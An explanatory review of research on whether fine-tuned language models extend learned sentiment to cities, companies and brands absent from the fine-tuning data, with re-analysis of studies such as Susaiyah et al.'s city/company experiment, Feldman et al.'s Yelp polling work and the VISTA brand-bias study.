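# Whether language models extend learned sentiment to entities absent from their fine-tuning data, and what determines it

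## What it means for sentiment to reach an unseen name

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large and varied body of text and adjust its internal numbers (its weights) to make the words that actually came next more probable. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of text, such as hotel reviews or one party's tweets, that someone has chosen for a purpose.

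A language model learns sentiment as well as vocabulary from the text it is fine-tuned on. If that text repeatedly praises a product, the model becomes more likely to write favourably after the product's name, as expected. It is much less clear how, if at all, fine-tuning changes what the model writes about things the text never named.

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on sentences that praise companies and criticise cities, including Altoona, Pennsylvania, but never mention Pearl City, Hawaii. When prompted with "Pearl City", will the model write less favourable text than the base model would? Susaiyah, Pandya and Härmä (2023) built nearly this case in *Opinion Mining Using Population-Tuned Generative Language Models* by replacing the dishes in restaurant reviews with company and city names.

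A language model has no separate entry for Altoona that fine-tuning could edit. The same weights produce the continuations for every name, so an adjustment that makes "The Altoona was dry" more probable will also change, at least slightly, what the model predicts after "Pearl City", "Nike" or "the Danube". The size and direction of that change have to be measured.

### Unseen is not the same as unknown

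An entity here is anything with a name that text can be about, such as a city, company, brand or person. A category is a kind of entity, such as cities. An entity is seen if the fine-tuning text names it and unseen otherwise. The model may still have learned about an unseen entity in pretraining, as it has for most real names.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted names in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text is public. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg, far down the list, 6.8 million times. Even if a researcher kept Luxembourg out of a fine-tuning set entirely, the model would already have been trained on those 6.8 million mentions.

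Countries are an easy case, though, because most entities are mentioned far less often. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a smaller corpus of 3.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), annotated with about 7.3 million entities. Of the roughly 4.3 million that have at least one hyperlink, about three-quarters have ten or fewer, and only some 13,000 have more than a thousand. Links undercount mentions (the corpus has 115 million links and 400 million mentions), but they still show fairly clearly that a few names appear in a great deal of text and millions appear in very little. A list of American towns will include names of both kinds.

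So whether a name is unknown to the model has to be tested separately. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between. They concede that a model can guess right about something it has no information on. Using a tool that splits the models' internal activity into separate components, they found some that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In their example sentences, "San Francisco" activates a component of the first kind and "Anthon" one of the second. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the smaller chat model refused nearly every question about unknown entities and even one about a famous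 basketball player.

Whether a name appears in the fine-tuning data is separate from whether the model knows it from pretraining. San Francisco can be unseen in fine-tuning and still be well known. A village with only three mentions in pretraining can appear in the fine-tuning data and still be almost unknown. An invented town is both unseen and unknown. This matters for claims about categories, because sentiment about cities can reach Pearl City *as a city* only if the base model or the name itself provides some indication that it is one.

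### Measuring the change

The basic measurement has few steps. Prompt the fine-tuned model with a name, alone or in a short neutral phrase. Sample many continuations. Give each a sentiment polarity, a score for how favourable the text is, from -1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Average the scores. Then do all of it again with the base model and the same prompt, and subtract:

$$\Delta(e) = \bar{s}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(e) - \bar{s}_{\text{base}}(e)$$

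where $e$ is the entity and $\bar{s}$ is the average polarity of the continuations.

Suppose five continuations of "Pearl City" from the fine-tuned model score +0.6, 0, -0.3, +0.4 and -0.2, which averages +0.10. Five from the base model score +0.5, +0.2, 0, +0.3 and -0.15, which averages +0.17. The change is -0.07. The individual scores are invented, but the averages match those Susaiyah and colleagues report for Pearl City, 0.101 after fine-tuning and 0.170 before. Fine-tuning made the model's sentiment toward Pearl City less positive, but this is visible only in comparison with the base model, because the fine-tuned average is still above zero.

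Five continuations are far too few to detect a shift of 0.07. If single scores typically vary by about 0.4 around their mean, the average of five has an uncertainty of about 0.18. Averaging over 1,000 continuations reduces the uncertainty to about 0.013.

Base models already treat names differently, so a study of fine-tuning has to subtract the differences that were there before. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) sampled 1,000 continuations of a sentence about a friend who is a baker from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and another 1,000 after changing only "baker" to "accountant". The continuations about the baker were more positive. In text from a model the researchers had trained themselves, human raters also found clearly different sentiment after "Libya is" and "Iceland is". Susaiyah and colleagues give such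 existing differences as their reason for comparing every fine-tuned model with the generic one.

Others have used similar measures. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, fine-tuned a model on the output of particular news outlets and divided its probability for an answer word by the original model's probability for that word. A ratio above 1 means the news text made the answer more likely. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used plain subtraction to measure political lean instead of sentiment in GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

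Subtraction removes whatever sentiment the base model already had, but it doesn't remove changes that fine-tuning made to the model as a whole, because those changes affect only the first average. A negative $\Delta$ for Pearl City is therefore not yet evidence that the model has learned anything about cities.

### Three things that fine-tuning could change

The sentiment could attach only to the trained names, so that sentiment toward Altoona falls and nothing else changes. It could attach to the category, so that sentiment falls toward every entity the model treats as a city, including Pearl City. Or the tone of all the model's output could shift, whatever the prompt names. Few researchers have argued for one of these possibilities over the others, so readers have to infer them from the results of studies with rather different aims.

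Each one predicts a different pattern of changes from the base model:

| What fine-tuning changed | Altoona (seen city) | Pearl City (unseen city) | The Danube (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment tied to the name | falls | no change | no change |
| Sentiment tied to the category | falls | falls | no change |
| General tone | shifts | shifts by the same amount | shifts by the same amount |

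The first and second rows differ on the unseen city, but the second and third differ only on the river. A study that measures only cities therefore can't show whether a model has become negative about cities in particular or negative in general.

Companies are also a useful comparison, because a general tone shift would move sentiment toward companies and cities in the same direction. If sentiment rises for unseen companies but falls for unseen cities, something more specific has affected at least one of the groups.

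All three effects can occur together. We can separate them by subtraction if we assume that they simply add up and that seen and unseen cities are otherwise alike, though neither assumption is guaranteed. Suppose sentiment changes by -0.30 for Altoona, a city in the fine-tuning data, by -0.12 for Pearl City, an unseen city, and by -0.05 for the Danube. The general shift is then -0.05, the category effect is -0.07 (the difference between Pearl City and the Danube), and the remaining -0.18 is specific to Altoona's name. A yes-or-no answer to whether the sentiment transferred would be inadequate here, because the category effect is real but most of the effect is on the trained name.

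A river is also a place, so if sentiment toward the Danube falls along with sentiment toward Pearl City, the model's overall tone may have changed, or it may have learned to disparage places in general. A second unrelated prompt, such as one about a violin, would help distinguish these explanations.

A general shift in sentiment has an ordinary cause, the register of the fine-tuning text. Restaurant reviews, for example, are full of delight and disgust, and a model trained on them for long enough may continue almost any prompt in the same voice, with a different average polarity from ordinary web text.

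A change in a model's answers after fine-tuning can be misleading, as Terry (2026) shows in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry fine-tuned one copy of a model to name teams from coastal American states as its favourite and another to name teams from the South, with about 100 examples each, and expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. On nine political questions, both copies' answers moved well away from the original model's, and on most of them they moved in similar ways. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy, its new answers might have been mistaken for Southern political views. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to voice opinions where the original declined to, or may have lost some coherence.

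In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) call this kind of change "drift". They trained models towards one of 24 traits at a time, such as power-seeking or cooperation, and measured how all the others changed from their baseline. Some change appeared whichever trait they targeted. They estimate the drift in a given trait by averaging its change over all the runs that targeted a different one. For sentiment, the equivalent would be the average change over many things unrelated to the fine-tuning text. Graham and colleagues instead fine-tuned a control model on balanced answers to the same economics questions that their left- and right-leaning sets used, so any change in the control can't be due to slant.

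### Who needs the answer

Some researchers try to infer a population's opinions from its text. Susaiyah and colleagues want to use fine-tuned models in place of questionnaires, for purposes including opinion polls and customer review analysis. Their method is to train a model on what a group has written, prompt it with a subject, and score the output. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) did this for American politics in *CommunityLM*. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and another on as many by Republicans. They then sampled 1,000 continuations of prompts such as "Joe Biden is the", scored each one -1, 0 or +1, and averaged the scores. For 30 people and groups from a national survey, comparing the two models' averages correctly identified the party that rated each one more favourably about 97% of the time.

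That result is strong, but it covers only entities seen in fine-tuning. All 30 names occur in both sets of tweets, and even the rarest, "Hispanic people", appears 28 times in the Democratic set and 21 times in the Republican set. Jiang and colleagues also compared the two fine-tuned models with each other without subtracting a base score. The Republican model was more negative overall, and an offset like that can skew a name-by-name comparison. Pretraining also contributed, since models they trained from scratch on the tweets reached only about 91% with the same type of prompt. They suspect that the gap comes from general knowledge about the named entities.

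People want to ask such models about much more than 30 names. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (2026) recommends CommunityLM to policy researchers as a way to probe a community's views "on arbitrary topics", which may well include topics that the community's tweets never touched. Similarly, according to *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), survey researchers most want predictions for the questions and groups that they haven't surveyed.

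The answer a user gets about an unseen name depends on which row of the table is true. If sentiment stays with trained names, the model returns roughly what the base model would have returned, and the user mistakes the opinions of the pretraining corpus for those of the population. If sentiment spreads through the category, the model extrapolates from the cities people mention and dislike, and disparages cities they never mention. That could be right, but nobody in the population has said it. If the general tone shifts, the user learns only that the population writes crossly. A deeper worry, which *Chronologic* (2026) raises about models of past societies, is that a model of a group's texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. That worry arises only if the method can infer the population's sentiment toward the unseen name from its texts.

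The other group wants to know how training data affects a model on subjects the data doesn't mention. Reading the data is an unreliable way to find out. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers predicted a dataset's side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. Testing the model only on subjects the data covers is also unreliable. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on survey answers from two opposed groups, in eleven mixtures from 0% to 100%. The models' answers were more lopsided than the mixture on questions the training data covered, but on other questions they leaned the same way by less, and the lean levelled off once either group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

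## The case that sentiment passes to the whole category

The basic reason to expect sentiment to pass to a whole category is that names of the same kind appear in the same kinds of sentence. Altoona and Pearl City, for example, both appear in pretraining text near mentions of mayors, high schools and weather forecasts, so a model trained to predict that text learns to process the two names in partly the same way. Fine-tuning that makes the model write unfavourably after "Altoona" is therefore likely to affect "Pearl City" too, and more than it affects an unrelated name.

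Susaiyah and colleagues build a version of this idea into their method. They treat a language model $G$ as a pair, $G = (G^l, G^o)$, in which $G^l$ holds grammar and common knowledge, such as the fact that an apple is a fruit, and $G^o$ holds opinions. They describe the two parts as only "somewhat independent". Two populations share $G^l$ and differ only in $G^o$, so fine-tuning on one population's text should change the opinions and leave the knowledge unchanged. If that is right, the fine-tuned model still classes Pearl City as a city, and a new opinion of cities will apply to it.

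A small calculation makes the case stronger. Suppose a model represents each company as a list of numbers (a vector) with two parts: $c$, which all companies share, and $u_e$, which belongs to company $e$ alone. Suppose also that the sentiment of what it writes about the company depends on the product $w \cdot (c + u_e)$, where $w$ is a set of weights that fine-tuning can adjust. Now fine-tune it on $N$ favourable sentences spread evenly over $K$ companies. If the individual parts all have the same length $|u|$ and are unrelated to one another and to $c$, the first step of training raises sentiment by

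$$\Delta_{\text{unseen}} = \eta N |c|^2 \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{seen}} = \eta N \left(|c|^2 + \frac{|u|^2}{K}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Seen and unseen companies both gain from the shared part. A seen company also gains something from its own name, but that extra is divided by the number of names. With one company in the training data, most of the effect could easily belong to that company. With 1,600, even an individual part with ten times the weight of the shared one ($|u|^2 = 10|c|^2$) would add less than 1%.

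Although real models have many layers and long training can fit sentiment to individual names, the calculation implies that if the data contains praise for a great many members of a category, sentiment toward the members it leaves out should rise about as much as sentiment toward those it includes. Criticism of a great many members should likewise lower sentiment toward both groups by about the same amount.

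### Cities and companies in place of dishes

The experiment by Susaiyah and colleagues comes close to those conditions. They started with about 300,000 sentences that Oraby, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Curate and Generate*, had extracted from Yelp restaurant reviews. Each sentence has 4 to 30 words and mentions a meat or seafood item, such as steak or crab. Susaiyah and colleagues replaced the food words with names of American cities or of companies from the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies. A sentence about juicy beef became "their ICICI Bank was juicy".

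The altered reviews are deliberately nonsensical. Web text contains many opinions about banks but hardly any about how juicy they are, so if the fine-tuned model praises companies as food, it must have learned to do so from those reviews.

A number $p$, the polarisation proportion, controls how strictly the corpus pairs companies with praise and cities with criticism:

| | Share naming companies | Share naming cities |
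|---|---|---|
| Favourable sentences | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| Unfavourable sentences | $1-p$ | $p$ |

At $p = 1$ all the praise goes to companies and all the criticism to cities. At $p = 0.8$ a fifth of the praise goes to cities and a fifth of the criticism to companies. At $p = 0.5$ a name's category does not predict its sentiment. At $p = 0$ the pairing is reversed.

Changing $p$ moves names around but doesn't change the amounts of favourable and unfavourable text. Fine-tuning on restaurant reviews should therefore affect a model's general tone about equally at every $p$. So if sentiment toward companies rises steadily as $p$ rises, a general tone shift can't explain the rise.

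Susaiyah and colleagues also kept a randomly chosen 20% of the cities and companies out of the training text, which would be around 400 of the companies. They then separately fine-tuned GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, three early open models, in versions with about 125 million parameters, which is very small by later standards. Each model made 30 passes through its corpus. In an earlier side experiment with the Bible as training text, 5 to 30 passes had seemed to work best, because fewer made the output too random and more made it too monotonous.

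The sentiment in the training data is noisier than the rule for $p$ suggests. Oraby and colleagues labeled every sentence with the sentiment of the whole review: negative for one or two stars, neutral for three, positive for four or five. In one of their examples, a three-star reviewer liked the food, mentioned a chicken wrap and complained about slow service. Had the reviewer given one star, the sentence would have been labeled negative, and anyone relying on the labels would have put a city in place of a dish the customer enjoyed. When five people rated 200 of the sentences, their average judgment differed from the label by 0.58 on a three-step scale. Oraby and colleagues considered that good enough for teaching a model to write in a chosen style, and it probably is. If Susaiyah and colleagues used the same labels, as seems likely, some of the criticism of cities wasn't originally criticism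 of the thing the city replaced. The same problem affects praise, though, so noisy labels alone can't explain why cities and companies would behave differently.

### Which names follow praise and criticism

To test the link from sentiment to names, Susaiyah and colleagues gave each model fine-tuned at $p = 1$ three favourable and three unfavourable openings, generated 1,000 continuations of each, and counted the cities and companies that appeared. Each table cell gives the number of cities, the number of companies and then, in brackets, the average sentiment of the generated text.

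| Opening | OPT | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like very much" | 121 / 250 (+0.2) | 180 / 541 (+0.3) | 295 / 555 (+0.2) |
| "we just love" | 142 / 292 (+0.5) | 197 / 537 (+0.3) | 255 / 644 (+0.3) |
| "it is so delicious" | 94 / 335 (+0.7) | 198 / 457 (+0.4) | 270 / 562 (+0.4) |
| "it is really bad" | 759 / 29 (-0.5) | 672 / 307 (-0.1) | 678 / 322 (-0.2) |
| "that makes me sick" | 367 / 68 (-0.6) | 513 / 457 (-0.2) | 325 / 454 (+0.1) |
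| "awful stuff" | 541 / 139 (-0.5) | 241 / 502 (+0.1) | 428 / 535 (+0.2) |

Before fine-tuning the models rarely mentioned either category. OPT, for instance, never produced more than seven cities or three companies per opening.

All three models clearly learned to put companies after praise, but the results for criticism are less uniform. OPT produced far more cities than companies after every unfavourable opening. GPT-2 produced more companies than cities after "awful stuff", and GPT-Neo did so after both "awful stuff" and "that makes me sick". Across the three unfavourable openings combined, both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo still produced more cities than companies (1,426 to 1,266 and 1,431 to 1,311), and Susaiyah and colleagues report those differences as statistically significant. But without "it is really bad", both models produced fewer cities than companies (754 to 959 in GPT-2 and 753 to 989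 in GPT-Neo).

The figures in brackets suggest a reason: in exactly those three exceptional cells, the model wrote text that was favourable on average despite the opening. Across all 18 cells, companies are in the majority where the average sentiment is positive, and cities where it is negative. So the models seem to have learned the pairing well in both directions, and the exceptions seem to have arisen because the attempt to make two of the models write something unpleasant failed.

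The counts combine names in the training text with names left out of it, so they don't yet show whether the sentiment extends to unseen names. A model that had only memorised which companies were praised and which cities were criticised could produce the same table.

The sample output also casts doubt on the assumption that fine-tuning leaves common knowledge intact. One continuation from OPT begins "It is so delicious that the Aegon melts in your mouth" (Aegon is an insurer). Another complains of lots of Clifton and little Albertville. The model has learned to use company and city names as names of food, at least in this kind of sentence, so its earlier knowledge of what a city is may not survive, even for names it was never trained to use as food. Susaiyah and colleagues warn that such narrow training may cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses knowledge it had before.

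### Twelve unseen names

To test whether the sentiment extends to names outside the training text, Susaiyah and colleagues prompted the model with six unseen cities and six unseen companies and scored what it wrote next. They don't say which model this was, but it was presumably the generic GPT-2, which they discuss alongside the scores. They also don't explain how they chose these twelve names from the ones they had held out.

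| Unseen name | Base | Fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkville | 0.047 | -0.027 | -0.075 |
| Pearl City | 0.170 | 0.101 | -0.069 |
| Johnstown | 0.049 | -0.002 | -0.051 |
| Brooklyn | 0.075 | 0.096 | +0.021 |
| New Braunfels | 0.148 | 0.191 | +0.042 |
| Fort Madison | 0.102 | 0.145 | +0.043 |
| Air France-KLM | 0.042 | 0.070 | +0.029 |
| PG&E | 0.056 | 0.188 | +0.132 |
| American Electric | 0.000 | 0.185 | +0.185 |
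| Nike | 0.128 | 0.330 | +0.202 |
| Korea Gas | 0.066 | 0.275 | +0.208 |
| Motorola Solutions | 0.029 | 0.393 | +0.364 |

(A few changes differ from the subtraction by 0.001 because of rounding.)

Susaiyah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning generally made sentiment more negative for cities and more positive for companies, and they write that the model "clearly learnt the biases" in the data. Their table supports this for companies, since sentiment rose for all six. But sentiment fell for only three of the cities and rose for the other three.

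The paper gives no averages for these changes, but they can be calculated from the individual figures. The six changes for cities have a mean of -0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.056. The standard error is 0.023, so the mean is well under one standard error from zero. The changes for companies have a mean of +0.187 with a standard error of 0.045, about four standard errors above zero.

| | Mean change | Standard error | 95% interval |
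|---|---|---|---|
| Six unseen cities | -0.015 | 0.023 | -0.07 to +0.04 |
| Six unseen companies | +0.187 | 0.045 | +0.07 to +0.30 |

Sentiment clearly rose for the unseen companies but showed no clear change for the unseen cities. With only six cities, a real average fall of up to about 0.07 is still possible, but a fall as large as the companies' rise is very unlikely.

Susaiyah and colleagues base their conclusion on a different comparison, between the text about cities and the text about companies. They found no significant difference before fine-tuning, but afterwards the city text is less favourable (p < 0.0001). That p-value presumably comes from counting each generated text as a separate observation. Counting each name once is better when the question is about other cities and companies, and it gives a p-value of about 0.02. Comparing the changes in score instead of the final scores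 strengthens their case. The gap between the categories is then 0.20 instead of 0.16, with a standard error of 0.05, because the base model's text was slightly more favourable to the cities.

That gap is evidence for the category view, since neither sentiment tied to the trained names nor a general tone shift would produce it. But it doesn't establish that the model learned anything negative about cities as a category, since a rise in sentiment toward companies would be enough to produce it.

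The category view could still be right about the cities if a general rise in sentiment hid their fall. Restaurant reviews are mostly favourable, and the fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote mildly favourable text even after "awful stuff", so fine-tuning may well have raised sentiment after any name. If the general rise was +0.086, halfway between the two averages, then category added a further 0.10 for companies and subtracted 0.10 for cities, as the view predicts. But the +0.086 is an assumption. If there was no general rise, category hardly affected sentiment after the unseen cities. The study has no prompts about unrelated things, such as a river or a violin, to decide between these possibilities, but it does have results at other values of $p$.

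Shared words in company names may explain some of the companies' rise. The fine-tuned OPT model's sample output praises Kansai Electric Power, so "American Electric" may have gained from containing the word "Electric", without the model treating it as a company. Shared words are unlikely to explain all of the rise, because Nike has no such word and rose by 0.202, though it is only one example.

### What happens as the pairing gets stronger

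For a fuller test, Susaiyah and colleagues fine-tuned the models at different values of $p$ and calculated the Pearson correlation between $p$ and sentiment toward each group. The correlation is +1 if sentiment rises along a straight line as $p$ rises, -1 if it falls along one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. If sentiment passes to the whole category, the correlation should be positive for companies and negative for cities, whether or not the names were in the training text.

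| | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | OPT | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen companies | +0.92 | +0.91 | +0.99 | + |
| Unseen companies | +0.89 | +0.88 | +0.79 | + |
| Seen cities | -0.91 | -0.76 | -0.87 | - |
| Unseen cities | +0.64 | +0.72 | +0.49 | - |

The results for unseen companies are the best evidence in the study. In three separately pretrained models, sentiment toward these companies followed $p$ almost as closely as sentiment toward companies in the training text. The models can't have learned it from the unseen companies' names, because the training text leaves them out. A change in general tone can't explain it either, because the balance of praise and criticism is the same at every $p$. The calculation with shared and individual parts predicts this result.

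By the same reasoning, sentiment toward unseen cities should have followed sentiment toward seen ones, but in all three models it rose slightly as the training text became harsher about cities. This also rules out the defence that a general rise in sentiment hid a category effect. A general rise would lift scores by about the same amount at every $p$, so a category effect would still produce a negative correlation between $p$ and sentiment toward unseen cities, rather than the positive one observed.

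Susaiyah and colleagues acknowledge the problem mildly, writing that the unseen cities show the least variance and "do not vary proportionally". The small variance matters because a correlation measures how regular a change is, not how large, so nearly flat scores can still produce a sizeable correlation. The positive sign probably means that the scores for unseen cities failed to follow the training, not that they reliably moved in the opposite direction. Even on that charitable reading, the view that sentiment passes to the whole category fails for one of the two categories.

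They suggest two reasons. One is class imbalance, where the fine-tuning data contained more text about one category than the other. Oraby and colleagues mention that negative sentences are less frequent in the original corpus, which at $p = 1$ would leave cities with less text than companies. The other is weak pretraining coverage. Many of the cities may have appeared too rarely in GPT-2's pretraining text for the model to associate them strongly with the category of cities. Both are reasonable guesses, and under either one, sentiment could still pass to the whole category, but only under certain conditions. But Susaiyah and colleagues tested neither explanation. They didn't train a model on equal amounts of text about each category or compare well-known unseen cities with obscure ones.

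In their conclusion, they call the models' ability to extend opinions to unseen members of a class "a novel finding", but omit the earlier qualification that it held for companies and not for cities. It would be more accurate to say that three small models extended praise and criticism to unseen companies but not to unseen cities.

In the rest of the paper, Susaiyah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on European Parliament debates, the works of Plato, the Bible and the Bhagavad Gita, and compared sentiment toward things such as the earth, the sun and the stars. They chose these subjects because all the texts mention them, so the comparison adds no evidence about entities absent from the fine-tuning data.

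### Removing the phrase "vegetarian options"

A year earlier, Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) had tried something similar with unaltered restaurant reviews in *Polling Latent Opinions*. Like the city and company study, theirs aims to replace opinion surveys with fine-tuned models, and they were interested in questions that the surveyed population had never addressed. As an illustration, they describe GPT-3 writing about an invented flightless bird, the Floober, which it placed in the same family as the ostrich and gave a plausible history. GPT-3 had extended its knowledge of a category to a new member, and they wanted to know whether opinion would extend in a similar way.

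They used the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and drew their text from 1.8 million Yelp reviews of American-style restaurants. They first fine-tuned the model on 50,000 reviews with the star ratings attached, then had it generate 10,000 reviews, of which 9,228 were usable. The overall distribution of ratings in these reviews matched the real one almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996.

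The model did much worse on a specific question. Of the 75 real reviews that contain the words "no vegetarian options", 59 are negative. When Feldman and colleagues prompted the model with "No vegetarian options", it wrote mostly favourable reviews, and the correlation between its star ratings and the real ones was -0.63. To get overwhelmingly one-star reviews, they had to open the prompt with three sentences insulting the place, the food and the staff.

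Feldman and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 wrote overly favourable reviews after "No vegetarian options" because it already tended to write four-star reviews before fine-tuning. So they trained it again on a corpus with equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. Its reviews after that phrase were still substantially more favourable than those of real customers. Another possible cause is the word "no". Feldman and colleagues mention elsewhere that language models of the time often ignored negation and would complete a sentence about who did *not* develop the theory of relativity with Einstein's name. A model that ignores the "no" would treat the phrase as describing a restaurant with vegetarian options, which is usually a good thing.

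Feldman and colleagues succeeded when they trained five models, one for each star rating, on 50,000 reviews each. The models produced favourable and unfavourable text in almost exactly the same proportions as real reviews at each rating. The researchers then repeated the procedure after removing every review that contained the phrase "vegetarian options". They prompted the models with "no", "some", "several" and "many" vegetarian options and used an automatic classifier to label each result positive or negative. They compared the results with 97 real three-star reviews that contained one of those phrases.

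| | Positive |
|---|---|
| Real three-star reviews | 40.3% |
| Model trained with the phrase | 40.7% |
| Model trained without the phrase | 37.6% |

(The counts that Feldman and colleagues list for the real reviews, 40 positive and 57 negative, actually come to 41.2%, but the difference hardly matters.)

This result seems impressive because the model had never seen the phrase in fine-tuning, yet it came within three percentage points of what customers write when they use it. Feldman and colleagues take it to mean that such a model can accurately answer questions that nobody asked the original population.

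The separate models greatly weaken that inference. A model trained only on three-star reviews learns to write in their lukewarm tone. Asked about vegetarian options, parking or the wallpaper, it will probably write another lukewarm review, and the classifier will label a similar share of those positive. The researchers set that tone when they chose the training reviews. To show that the model had extended an opinion to vegetarian options in particular, they would need to show that its answers about vegetarian options differ from its answers about other things in the way that customers' answers do, and they report no such comparison.

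In the paper's own counts of real three-star reviews, 4 of the 17 with "no vegetarian options" are positive, compared with 8 of the 14 with "some vegetarian options". A model that had learned how customers feel about vegetarian food should show a similar difference between the two prompts. The published percentages pool all four prompts, so a model whose output didn't depend on the words "no" and "some" could score just as well.

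The real figure is also uncertain. With only 97 reviews, the 40.3% has a standard error of about 5 points, so anything from 30% to 50% is compatible with it. Feldman and colleagues also show that their model's output came closer to the real percentage than small random samples of the real reviews did. On their measure, the model trained without the phrase had an average error of 3.9, against 20 for samples of eight reviews. But this comparison mostly reflects sample size, because eight reviews make a very noisy sample and the researchers took 1,000 texts from the model at a time.

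Whether the subject was really absent is also debatable. Feldman and colleagues removed reviews containing the exact phrase, so a review that praised the veggie burger or complained about the lack of vegan dishes could stay in. Such reviews give a model direct evidence of what customers think about vegetarian food, even though the wording differs. This objection is harder to make for Pearl City, which has no synonym that the filter could have missed.

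Their result is compatible with the category view but gives it little support, because a general tone learned from three-star reviews would explain the figures equally well. The failures are more informative. GPT-2 kept writing pleasant reviews after an unpleasant opening in both studies, though one used real dishes and the other cities and companies. A small model that is hard to push into negative text is a poor test of whether criticism has spread.

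### Small models and larger ones

Another early study, *Characterizing Latent Perspectives of Media Houses Towards Public Figures* (Srivatsa and Srinivasa, 2023), tested a GPT-2 model on ten people missing from its second round of fine-tuning. These people were not unseen, however, because the first round had used full news articles about them.

The early evidence for the category view therefore rests only on the results for unseen companies, in models of about 125 million parameters. Susaiyah and colleagues expected larger models to do better because they reason better about meaning. That is plausible, since a larger model probably identifies more reliably which names are cities. But larger models could also do worse, because they have more capacity to learn separate facts about separate names.

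Later work on much larger models has found that training affects their answers on subjects absent from the data. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 slanted answers about economics and found matching shifts on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, but they tested new topics, not held-out names. Parikh's *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examined brands, which are closer to the case of Nike and Korea Gas. It studied preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. In three series of open models, this training moved the choice of brand by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the pairs contained almost no brands. But the models came to prefer some brands over others in the same category, such as Brooks over Nike in running shoes, so they had not learned a sentiment about the category as a whole.

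## The case that it stays with the trained names, or changes the model's general tone

In a 2026 experiment on brands, training a model to criticise one famous company had very little effect on what it wrote about other companies. This is the best evidence that sentiment stays with the trained name. The evidence for a change in general tone comes mostly from models trained on political text, which show both effects together.

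### One brand at a time

In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) created models with a known bias to test a method for auditing vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They fine-tuned three open models with seven or eight billion parameters separately for each of five brands (Uber, Starbucks, Boeing, TikTok and Volkswagen), making 15 runs. The training set for each run held 100 questions with images about the brand, all with negative answers, and 100 control questions on unrelated subjects with balanced answers.

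They then asked the models 100 questions about each brand and sampled ten answers to each. GPT-5.2 rated each answer's sentiment toward the company from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore the tone of the rest of the text. The table gives the share of answers rated 1 or 2, averaged over the five brands.

| | Trained brand, before | Trained brand, after | Four other brands, before | Four other brands, after |
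|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7% | 85% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6% | 56% | 6% | 6% |
| InternVL2 | 5% | 71% | 5% | 7% |

LLaVA-1.5 originally responded to a photograph of a Boeing factory by describing a major aircraft manufacturer, but after fine-tuning it wrote about cost-cutting at the expense of passenger safety.

Liao and colleagues also trained 15 models on neutral descriptions of the brand in place of the criticism. This separates the effect of criticising a brand from the effect of fine-tuning on it at all. (The starting figures differ slightly from those above.)

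| Training answers about the brand | Negative about that brand | Negative about the others |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 8.9% | 5.3% |
| Neutral | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Negative | 72.3% | 6.4% |

Replacing neutral answers with negative ones raised criticism of the trained brand by 59.6 points and of the other brands by 0.6 points, about a hundredth as much. If even a tenth of the increase had spread, criticism of the other brands would have risen by about six points.

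The measure could miss a mild spread, because an answer that goes from warm to lukewarm doesn't count as negative. The other brands are also rather distant from the target. Nobody asked the model trained against Boeing about Airbus, or the one trained against Uber about Lyft. Still, the other brands are all well known, and a model that had become negative about companies in general should have criticised them more.

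The difference in the number of trained names may explain why sentiment spread readily to unseen companies in the 2023 experiment with altered restaurant reviews but hardly at all here. In the calculation with shared and individual parts, the extra effect on a trained name nearly disappears with 1,600 companies and is largest with one. If there is one trained company and the individual part has ten times the weight of the shared part, the effect on other companies is only 1/11 (9%) of the effect on the trained one.

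But 9% is still well above 1%. Getting down to 1% would require the individual part to have about 99 times the weight of the shared part. (This assumes the share of negative answers rises in proportion to sentiment, which is only roughly true.) So the number of names probably isn't the whole explanation.

The content of the criticism may matter as much. Liao and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus write critical but factually grounded answers, which for Boeing meant crashes and design flaws. Those facts about Boeing give a model no reason to expect worse coffee from Starbucks. A sentence like "The Altoona was dry" contains no fact about Altoona and would make as much sense with any other city's name.

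The brands are also well known, so the base models probably had plenty of separate information about each one. The images give a second cue, such as a logo or a storefront, to which company a question is about. The models are also more than fifty times the size of the ones that learned to praise companies as food. Any of these differences could have confined the criticism to the trained brands, and the experiment changes all of them at once.

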